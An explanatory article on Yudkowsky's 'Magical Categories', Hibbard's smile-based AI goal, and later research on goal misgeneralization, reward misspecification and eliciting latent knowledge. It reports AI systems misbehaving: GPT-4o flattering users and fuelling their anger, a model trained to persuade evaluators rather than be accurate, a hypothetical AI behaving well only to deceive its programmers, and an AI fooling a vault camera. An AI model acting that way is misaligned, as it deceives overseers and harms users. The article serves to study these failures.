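# Yudkowsky's "Magical Categories": will a learner pick up the concept its trainers meant?

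## Hibbard's smile detector and Yudkowsky's objection

*Magical Categories* is an essay on machine learning and human values that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published online in August 2008. It discusses a plan to make very powerful machines safe by training a machine to recognize happiness from many examples of happy people, then making happiness, as the machine has learned it, the machine's goal. Yudkowsky argued that the machine might learn something other than what its trainers meant, that nobody would notice while the machine was weak, and that a powerful machine pursuing the wrong goal could cause a disaster, such as filling a galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

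Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed the plan, and the essay grew out of a 2006 argument between him and Yudkowsky. The essay makes two claims that are easily confused. The first is that a learner will draw the boundary of a concept such as "smile" in the wrong place. The second is that a system may pursue something people did not want even when it draws every boundary correctly. Evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the other.

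In supervised learning, people supply labelled examples, such as photographs marked "smile" or "no smile", and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the labels and can sort new photographs. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, and rewards or penalties make some behaviours more likely and others less. Many different rules will usually fit the same training experience equally well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of them over the others. Examples include a preference for short rules and a design that makes a program quicker to pick up edges in a picture than overall brightness.

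### The proposal of 2001

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and machines far beyond human ability soon after. He did not think that rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics could keep them harmless, because laws are ambiguous and someone has to judge how they apply. He disliked the idea of a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He considered learning essential to intelligence, and learning needs values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. In people those values are emotions, he argued, so machines should have emotions too, above all an unconditional love for all humans.

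He proposed to build this love in two steps. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it.

Besides smiles, Hibbard wanted the machines to predict future happiness, health and wealth, and to treat those predictions as values. He warned against reducing everything to one number, such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and gives the most attention to those who need it most.

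Yudkowsky used the two-step passage as an example of technical failure in a book chapter that he circulated as a draft in 2006 and later posted as a contribution to the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2007). In it, he asks whether a trained network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face, and whether a superintelligence wired to that network would tile the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than people do. He thought it unfair to assume a version of his idea that failed at "discriminations that are trivial to current humans". Yudkowsky replies at length to that phrase in the 2008 essay.

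### The tanks and the count of concepts

Yudkowsky begins with a story he had heard in several versions. US Army researchers want to train a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many small connections) to spot camouflaged tanks. They take 200 photographs, half of tanks among trees and half of trees alone, and train the network on 100 of them until it gets every one right. It also gets the 100 photographs they held back right. The Pentagon then runs its own tests and finds the network no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

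Yudkowsky cautioned that the tank story might not be fact, and it probably isn't. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected printed versions going back to 1992 and found no primary source for any of them. The versions contradict one another on nearly every detail. Yudkowsky wrote that the tanks were photographed on cloudy days, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that it was sunny, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed two rolls of film that were developed differently. Branwen's best guess is that the story began with an audience member's remark at a conference in the early 1960s. In an email reproduced in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did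 not report that anyone confirmed this. The Army did sponsor work on tanks in aerial photographs at about that time, by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, but Branwen points out that their method included a step that removes absolute brightness from the image.

So the story illustrates a real limit on testing, though it has no weight as evidence. Success on held-back examples gives statistical grounds for confidence only about further examples that come from the same source in the same way. The held-back photographs were taken in the same weather as the training photographs, but the Pentagon's were not. Engineers call inputs that differ in kind from the training data "out of distribution", and a perfect test score does not guarantee that the system will handle them correctly.

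Yudkowsky next counts the concepts a learner has to choose among. In machine learning, a concept is a rule that includes or excludes each possible example. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts for classifying them.

The reasoning is easier to check on a smaller picture. An image two pixels wide and two pixels high, with each pixel black or white, has 2^4 = 16 possible forms. A concept gives a yes or a no for each form, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 concepts. If a trainer labels eight of the sixteen images, each label halves the number of concepts that still fit, leaving 2^8 = 256, one for every way of labeling the other eight images. For any unlabeled image, 128 of these concepts count it as positive and 128 as negative, whatever the trainer's labels were. Even after fifteen labels, two concepts remain,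 and they classify the last image differently. The examples alone therefore don't determine how to classify unseen images, and a learner that does better than a coin toss on them does so because of its inductive bias.

A good bias can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008) illustrates this with a textbook exercise about which days suit tennis. If a day has one of three kinds of sky and one of two values each for temperature, humidity and wind, there are 24 possible days and 2^24 = 16,777,216 concepts. A learner restricted to rules that fix some of the features and ignore the rest, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind", has only 109 rules to choose from, counting the one that rejects every day. With a fifth feature that has two values, it has 325 rules, and about nine examples can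 narrow these to one if each example eliminates about half of the remaining rules. An unrestricted learner would have to see all 48 possible days. But the restricted learner cannot represent "sunny or warm", no matter how many examples it sees.

The count shows that a learner's bias decides which concept it learns, but it doesn't show that any particular learner's bias will be bad. Later critics have also disputed how much the count proves about real networks, which are more likely to learn some concepts than others.

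### What counts as a smile

Yudkowsky then applies the point to Hibbard's detector. He imagines an AI trained on eleven labelled items, with three smiles marked positive and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car marked negative. The AI grows into a superintelligence and meets a second batch, which contains another smile, more frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories (plants that build things molecule by molecule) and two molecular smileys, the tiny manufactured faces of the example. One rule that fits all eleven labels accepts only the human smile from the new batch, while another that fits them equally well also accepts both molecular smileys. Which rule the AI adopts depends on how it performs induction, but the correct rule depends on what its makers want.

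This is why Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's talk of trivial discriminations missed the problem. A computer can discriminate between two images by comparing them pixel by pixel and finding a difference. Classifying an image requires deciding which category it belongs to, and no extra pixel in the image records the answer. In an email to Hibbard on 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky supposed that the Army had wanted a weather detector all along and had used the same photographs with the same labels. A network that learned to find tanks would then have looked stupid, so the pictures alone don't determine whether the tank detector or the weather detector is the success.

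Yudkowsky argues that people find the molecular smiley an easy case because they consult their wishes without noticing. In his account, Hibbard knows that a molecular smiley is not a smile because he knows he does not want his AI to make them. Someone sorting artworks might say with equal confidence that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Yudkowsky calls such a concept an unnatural category because its boundary depends on the many values of the people who use it. A learner that lacks those values has no simple regularity in the world from which to learn the boundary.

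Yudkowsky extends the argument with the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with catastrophic brain damage whose family fought in court over whether doctors should keep her alive. Suppose an AI learns the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greeks. It could not learn from any number of such pictures whether ending Schiavo's life support is murder. In the smiley example, the trainers know the answer and could have added a label. Here, the considerations that matter had never come up when anyone labelled the ancient examples, so the labels contain no information about them. This claim is stronger than the one the count supports, because even a learner with thoroughly human biases would lack the answer. People who share those biases disagreed bitterly about the real case.

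Yudkowsky attributes Hibbard's confidence to two mistakes. People underestimate how complicated their value-laden concepts are, because they apply them unconsciously and rarely imagine the borderline cases that would reveal the complexity. They also make a mistake he calls anthropomorphic optimism. A classification that would serve their own ends badly seems stupid in itself to them, so they infer that a superintelligence would avoid it. The "magical category" of the title is a simple word, such as "good" or "happy", that a designer expects to produce all the machine's desired behaviour once a network has been trained on some examples.

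### Smiles learned perfectly

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard the disputed point for the sake of argument, and supposes that the AI's concept of a smile matches Hibbard's own judgement on every human facial expression. While the AI is weak, it can obtain smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is superintelligent and has its own molecular manufacturing, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies. Better classification would not prevent this, because the AI has classified correctly throughout and the mistake was choosing smiles as the thing to maximise.

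One commenter on *Magical Categories* observed that the smiles an AI could get from its programmers are negligible compared with those it could manufacture later, so an AI that understood its position would behave well mainly to deceive them. Another found the smileys absurdly implausible and suggested an AI that puts a drug in the water supply and leaves everyone profoundly content. The drug is arguably the more troubling case for Hibbard, because he aimed for happiness and used smiles only as a sign of it, and a drugged, contented population might pass a very good test for happiness.

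Both examples rest on the complexity of value thesis, which holds that what humans want cannot be reduced to something simple such as happiness. Yudkowsky had illustrated it in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you own an Outcome Pump, a device that changes probabilities to bring about whatever result you specify. You specify that she should get far from the centre of the building. The building explodes and flings her body clear. You wanted her alive and uninjured, among other things, but you specified only distance. The pump has to change the odds a great deal to produce this result, since people in burning buildings are rescued by firefighters far more often than they are thrown out by explosions. A smaller change would probably bring an ordinary rescue, which suggests that a crude goal becomes more dangerous as the device pursuing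 it becomes more powerful.

His essay "Value is Fragile" (2009) considers the long-run consequences. According to the LessWrong discussion guide *Rationality Reading Group*, it argues that designers who left out just one thing that people value could still produce a dull or pointless future. Yudkowsky (2011) presented the argument at an academic conference in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, which also cites Hibbard's 2001 article. "Friendly AI" is his term for the task of building a self-improving machine whose effects are good. He thought the task was solvable but that the simple designs people tend to propose when they first hear of it would fail, and he recommended that machines learn human values in detail. The title of the paper's longer version states the thesis, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*.

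Complexity of value is relevant to both of the essay's claims. It makes "smile" hard to learn, because what counts as a smile depends on everything else people care about. It also makes smiles a poor goal, because a machine that maximises one valued thing has no reason to preserve the others. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a LessWrong post, accepts that human values are complex but argues that a good future could still be simple, since an agent with fully human values might create a simple world.

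### The replies of Hibbard and Legg

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the smiley scenario was incoherent because it requires an AI that is clever enough to take control of the galaxy but can't tell a tiny smiley from a person. He also complained that Yudkowsky had blamed him for the failings of primitive neural networks. Hibbard used "reinforcement learning" to mean a kind of problem, without specifying an algorithm. In the emails he pressed Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning failed to produce intelligence or produced unfriendly intelligence.

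Yudkowsky said that for present purposes he meant unfriendly. He gave his fullest reason in an email of 6 June 2006. He thought Hibbard was picturing an AI that inspects its own goals and rejects them if they look silly. He argued that the AI is the code, and it runs on whatever rule its training has produced. A young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so its trainers never have a reason to tell it that they do not count. By the time it can make them, a vast number of smileys will outweigh any frowns from its makers. He thought extra computing power would not help, since even a network the size of a planet would have learned to recognize the weather from those photographs.

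That last remark was a thought experiment, and later practice only partly supports it. Branwen argues that a modern image network would be much less likely to learn brightness instead of the intended concept. Engineers routinely brighten, darken and crop their training pictures, and they start from networks already trained on a million or more varied images. These measures change the data and the bias as well as the size of the network, so they don't refute Yudkowsky's narrow point about size. But they also show that ordinary engineering supplies a good part of what was missing, which fits poorly with his insistence that the problem cannot be patched.

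Hibbard's better argument relied on agreement among people. In a message of 15 June 2006, Hibbard accepted Yudkowsky's correction that the AI must "classify in the same way humans do", but maintained that a capable learner would. Hibbard argued that people could not understand one another without shared classifications, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn them too if its learning is reinforced by agreement with humans. This is a strong reply to the molecular smiley example, since few things are more widely agreed than that a molecular smiley is not a human being. It is weaker against the Schiavo case, where there was no consensus to learn, and Hibbard conceded that ambiguous cases would remain.

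The proviso about reinforcement came from a revised design. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard had already replaced fixed recognition with two sets of processes that keep learning. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reinforcement is agreement from the humans it currently recognises. The second learns how to act, and its reinforcement is human happiness as the first set judges it. Long-term happiness was to weigh heavily, unhappiness was to weigh more than happiness, and the dead were to count as maximally unhappy so that the machine would gain nothing by killing unhappy people. Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he repudiated the hard-wiring he had proposed in 2001 and asked him to criticise the newer paper. He was still not sure that hard-wiring must end badly, but he said he would step in if anyone tried to build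 a superintelligence that way.

Yudkowsky offered a footnote but saw no important difference between the designs. If human approval defines happiness for the machine, he wrote, it can build tiny molecular speakers that chirp approval. In the 2008 essay, the machine mass-produces things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. The revision answers part of his case, since correction continues after the machine leaves the laboratory. But the recognisers learn from the agreement of whatever they already count as human, so an early error about who is human would corrupt the signal meant to correct it.

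Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, took a middle position in the comments on the 2008 essay. He agreed that maximising happy faces was a bad idea, because the goal is too shallow to reflect the intention behind it. But he thought Hibbard was right about something more basic. He argued that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people and fill the world with smileys as a result.

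Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would certainly notice that a molecular smiley is unusual, but that this does not decide whether it counts as a smile. The smile of someone who has lost half their face to a burn is also unusual. He also argued that there is no single deep abstraction for each thing: an apple is a red object, a product of evolution and an economic good. Whether different learners nevertheless tend to converge on the same abstractions later became a research question. Yudkowsky added that Legg's point, if correct, counted against Hibbard's plan, because a machine that valued smiling faces and never mistook them for happiness would go on pursuing the faces. Legg had acknowledged in his comment that a machine with that goal could still turn the world into happy faces, and would do it on purpose.

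## Trained systems that learned a different rule from the one intended

The tank story has no known source, but documented cases resemble it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) lists several from image recognition. A program for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler. A program for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays reported it more often in images from hospitals with sicker patients. In another case, which reverses Hibbard's problem, two researchers trained a program to recognise criminals by their faces. Critics suggested that the non-criminals in the photographs were smiling and the criminals frowning, so the program may have been detecting smiles.

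In those cases, people had to work out afterwards what the program had learned. Since 2022, researchers have also created this problem on purpose. They choose two rules that both fit the training examples, then test the system on cases where the rules lead to different behavior to see which one it follows.

### A smiling face marked SAD

In 2022, the company Aligned AI released HappyFaces, a set of test images that each show a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have the word HAPPY and unsmiling faces always have SAD. A network can match every label by learning to read either the face or the word. A smiling face marked SAD has no correct label until someone specifies whether the network should recognise expressions or read text. Yudkowsky had made the same point to Hibbard with his imaginary weather detector.

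Ordinary training produces a network that follows one rule, with no indication that another was available. The task in HappyFaces is to produce two classifiers, one for each rule, with the help of unlabelled images in which all four combinations of face and word occur. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes an algorithm, DivDis, that can do this. It trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which classifies the image separately. Training penalises heads for getting labelled images wrong, and also for giving answers on the unlabelled images that make another head's answers easy to predict. Two heads that both classify by the word incur this second penalty. If faces and words vary independently, a head that uses the word and a head that uses the face avoid it. The algorithm then picks out the images on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them,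 and the algorithm keeps the head that best matches those labels. One label, such as for a smiling face marked SAD, can be enough to choose between the face and word heads.

DivDis depends heavily on what the unlabelled images contain, and works best when face and word conflict in about half of them. If they conflict in only a tenth, the two correct heads will agree on nine images out of ten, and the penalty for predictability pushes the network away from that pair of heads. Aligned AI's own method scored 0.925 at that level of conflict. A system that got the two familiar combinations right and guessed at the other two would score 0.75.

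Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, said in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* that even the number of rules is a human judgement. He imagined images of a zero above a zero, labelled "zero", and a one above a one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could equally well use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ, so those two features become the rules worth keeping.

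This limits how much the method could help Hibbard's detector. If no molecular smiley appears among the unlabelled images, nothing leads the algorithm to separate manufactured smiles from human ones. The first one the system encounters could reveal the ambiguity, but that helps only if it waits for an answer before acting.

### Agents that run past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same ambiguity in programs that act. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the trained agent still got through the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went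 to the right-hand end.

The researchers next made the end wall permeable to find out what the agent had learned. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right. The system also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. So one training run, with a correct reward, had produced two different wrong rules in the same system.

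Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system trained with correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Shah and colleagues found an unplanned example in an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which changed from one episode to the next. The agent received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner program often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a program that moved at random.

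The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. But a penalty changes a system's rule only during training. After training, the penalty is just another input, and this agent had not learned to leave its partner in response to it. Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Hibbard, that an AI runs on whatever rule its training has produced.

An agent that is simply incompetent fails differently. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. It earned little reward but did not accumulate penalties, because its skills had stopped working. With the anti-expert, the agent still had its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

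Reward misspecification means rewarding or labelling something other than what was wanted. In misspecification, as Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralization, the system does something unwanted and still scores highly on the reward its designers wrote. The CoinRun agent is a case of goal misgeneralization, because it reached the end of the level without the coin and so scored badly on its own training reward. Yudkowsky's AI that wires people's faces into smiles is a case of misspecification, because smiles are what its makers told it to produce. In Hibbard's 2001 design, a detector that wrongly accepted molecular smileys would also have caused misspecification, because its mistake would have become part of the second machine's reward.

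Later evidence suggests that CoinRun does not support Yudkowsky's second claim, that a system may understand what people want and pursue something else. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained two controllers to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand over to an expert. The controller that saw the game screen asked for help only when the coin was visible. The other saw only the agent's internal representation of the screen, and it asked more often when the coin was absent, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all, in which case the agent could not have been choosing the wall over it.

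Which wrong rule a system learns depends on its inductive bias, which researchers have begun to measure. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and others on two in succession, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. These agents generally favoured shape over colour. The two results suggest that such networks do not all share a single bias.

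Brown and Young also gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, and reversing the order of two targets could change the final preferences. They then built a simple model that predicted an agent's preferences from its training history. Yudkowsky observed that what an AI learns depends on how it performs induction. This result goes further by showing that, in toy mazes, researchers can partly predict what it learns.

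### Attempts at a remedy

Yudkowsky called the tank problem "not an unsolvable problem but … an unpatchable problem". In *Magical Categories* he said there were deep ways to address it but did not describe them.

The obvious remedy for CoinRun is to move the coin during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin wherever it was, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

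This patch appears to have worked, but the researchers knew what to vary because they had built the trap themselves. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, and designers will not think of them all. They imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user's meetings with friends, and keeps doing so after the pandemic begins.

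A small amount of variety may also fail. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the mazes, and a mouse can earn a reward of at most 1 in each maze. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses nothing in 99% of the mazes and at most 1 in each of the others. Its average reward is therefore within 0.01 of the best possible, so a training process that stops within that margin may produce this mouse.

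Their remedy uses regret, the difference between what the agent earned in a maze and what the best possible agent would have earned there. A second program, the adversary, keeps choosing the mazes with the highest regret. Against the corner-seeking mouse, it chooses mazes with the cheese somewhere else, so regret that averaged at most 0.01 can rise close to 1. If training reduces an agent's average regret to at most 0.01 on the worst possible mixture of mazes, its average regret will also be at most 0.01 on any other mixture of the same mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

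Their experimental results were less clear-cut than the theorem. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of three games until about 10% of the training levels separated the two goals, and in the third game until about 1% did. In the cheese game, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels separated the goals. The strongest version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 did, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score. When the same adversary instead estimated that score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in a game about collecting keys to open chests.

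Regret-based training is more than a patch, because nobody has to identify the wrong goal in advance. However, it needs situations in which the intended and wrong goals differ, and a correct reward in those situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that without such situations, there is no guarantee that the agent will learn the intended goal. If the same behaviour is best for two goals throughout training but not elsewhere, training on one may produce a capable agent that pursues the other. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens. A molecular smiley could meet both requirements if the adversary had a simulator rich enough to produce one, since people agree on how to label it. The Schiavo case doesn't meet the second requirement, because people did not agree on the label.

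Armstrong and his colleagues at Aligned AI applied the idea of keeping several hypotheses, previously used on images, to games. In *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), an agent trained with the coin at the right, then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward there. An algorithm used the agent's recordings to derive two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a typical image for each and chose the reward for reaching the coin. The agent then practised in the new levels with that reward.

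| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always goes right | 55.50% |
| Agent with ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Agent pursuing the average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent pursuing the reward a person chose | 71.70% |

The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong for an agent that misses the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The agent with ordinary training had no practice in the new levels, so practice may account for some of the improved agent's gain. Still, the improved agent turned back for a coin it had passed, where the ordinary agent kept jumping at the wall. The result fits Yudkowsky's argument well. The algorithm found the ambiguity without help, but a person had to specify which reward was correct, because that depended on what people wanted.

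A system could also notice that a situation is unfamiliar and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this in CoinRun, letting the agent hand control to an expert when it was uncertain which action to take or when the scene looked abnormal. The expert's help improved the agent's results. But a network that does not represent the coin cannot detect that the coin has moved, and when the agent relied on its uncertainty about what to do, it mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than that method and about as well as looking for abnormal scenes.

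Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark for deciding when to ask, covering several kinds of environment. In later work on language models, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gave leading coding models tasks with three to five pieces of information missing, ambiguous or contradictory. With full information, the models solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 4–24%. They often filled gaps with confident assumptions. Training helped a smaller model, which was rewarded for relevant questions. It learned to ask better ones and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on.

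Asking is a deeper remedy than adding another label because it can deal with cases the designers did not foresee. But each gap in HiL-Bench had one definite answer, which the system could get by asking the right question, while a person asked about Schiavo might have no settled answer.

### Thumbs-up ratings as a reward

Outside games, it is often hard to tell whether a system learned the wrong rule from correct feedback or the feedback itself was wrong. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, once gave detailed advice on how to shoplift. Shah and colleagues first suggest that it had seen mostly harmless questions in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had also told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness. If the raters would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the model had learned their preferences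 correctly and the feedback was wrong.

The evidence is clearer for OpenAI's update of 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Several reward signals rate the model's answers during reinforcement learning. For this update, OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

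OpenAI's early assessment was that training on user ratings, together with changes to how the model used memory and newer data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

A thumbs-up is the closest equivalent in a deployed product to the smile in Hibbard's plan. Both are signs that a person is pleased, and both usually accompany something better, such as a useful answer or a happy life. Flattery really does earn approval from some users, so the model could go wrong without mistaking anything else for a thumbs-up. The episode is therefore a case of misspecification, and it supports Yudkowsky's second claim more directly than CoinRun does.

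OpenAI's tests failed to reveal the problem for much the same reason as the held-back tank photographs in the story. Before release, the company gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The users liked the model, but these measures recorded the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged, so they were poorly suited to showing that approval was the wrong target. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response.

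By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. The biggest difference between this case and Yudkowsky's scenario is that his AI becomes too powerful for anyone to withdraw.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to achieve with flattery, but it is still a sign of what people want, and a capable system might find other ways to produce it. OpenAI went further in its second account, promising to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model based on testers' judgement, even when user ratings looked good.

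Ratings can also reward persuasiveness rather than accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but did not make it more accurate. The evaluators were trying to reward correct answers, but the training strengthened whatever made an answer look correct to them.

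Most of the remedies for CoinRun would not have helped with GPT-4o. Ratings from more varied conversations would still have leaned towards agreeable answers. A regret-based adversary would have searched for conversations in which the model earned fewer thumbs-up than it could have, and training on those might have made it better at flattery.

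## Locating a human concept inside a learner's own model

Designers might attach the goal to what people want, as represented in the machine's own model of the world, instead of rewarding a sign of it, such as a smile or a thumbs-up. They would then have to find the part of the model that corresponds to "happiness", or even to something as simple as "diamond". Yudkowsky calls this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things that a model represents as existing.

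### Diamonds in a universe without atoms

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify a machine with almost unlimited computing power that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He chose diamond because it can be defined precisely, as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. This avoids most of the dispute over values that surrounds "smile".

His companion page, *Ontology identification*, starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its inputs. The program that predicts best may well contain a detailed model of the world, but its format is unknown, so the designer has no general way to read off the number of diamonds. The designer can only define the goal in terms of the inputs, such as pictures of diamonds, and the agent could satisfy that goal by taking over its own webcam.

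Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and restrict the agent to models built from indivisible atoms. They can now write a goal that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Then the agent sees the results of nuclear physics experiments. A person would decide that carbon had been nuclei with six protons all along, but this agent cannot represent a universe of nuclei. The simplest explanation available to it is that an enormous computer, made of atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling the webcam. The agent therefore tries to make diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer, and it is not clear what it would do in ours.

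Yudkowsky called the missing step utility rebinding and wrote that nobody had a candidate formula for it. He expected a real system to need such a formula long before it discovered new physics, because the system might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

There had been one attempt for very small models. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considered an agent that adopts a new model when its goal assigns a value to each state of the old one. His method matches each new state to one or more old states, gives each match a probability, and assigns the new state the probability-weighted average of the old states' values. To choose the matches, a program searches for a pair of translations between the models, one in each direction. Translating a state from either model into the other, predicting an action's effect there and translating the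 result back should give nearly the right prediction.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The new right-hand end received a value of 1 and the other squares 0, which agrees with common sense.

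The right-hand end is an easy goal to translate because the agent can see it. If the goal had been the third square in the old corridor, the same translation would give the new fourth square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, so the agent would head for the fourth. But whoever set the goal might have wanted the third square from the left. In the old corridor, that was also the square next to the right-hand end, and neither model records which description mattered. De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, needs too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

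Yudkowsky's diamond machine faces the same difficulty when it learns about neutrons and has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. He compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Any new definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities will include or exclude chimpanzees, so translating the concept also decides a question about values.

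### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, posed the problem for trained networks. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out actions whose predicted videos they like. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera keeps showing it. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted the video.

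The obvious remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the answers for cases they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both get all these cases right. The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond and uses it to report where the diamond is. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

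| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| Diamond stolen in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond stolen, camera fooled undetectably | Gone | In the room | None they can rely on |

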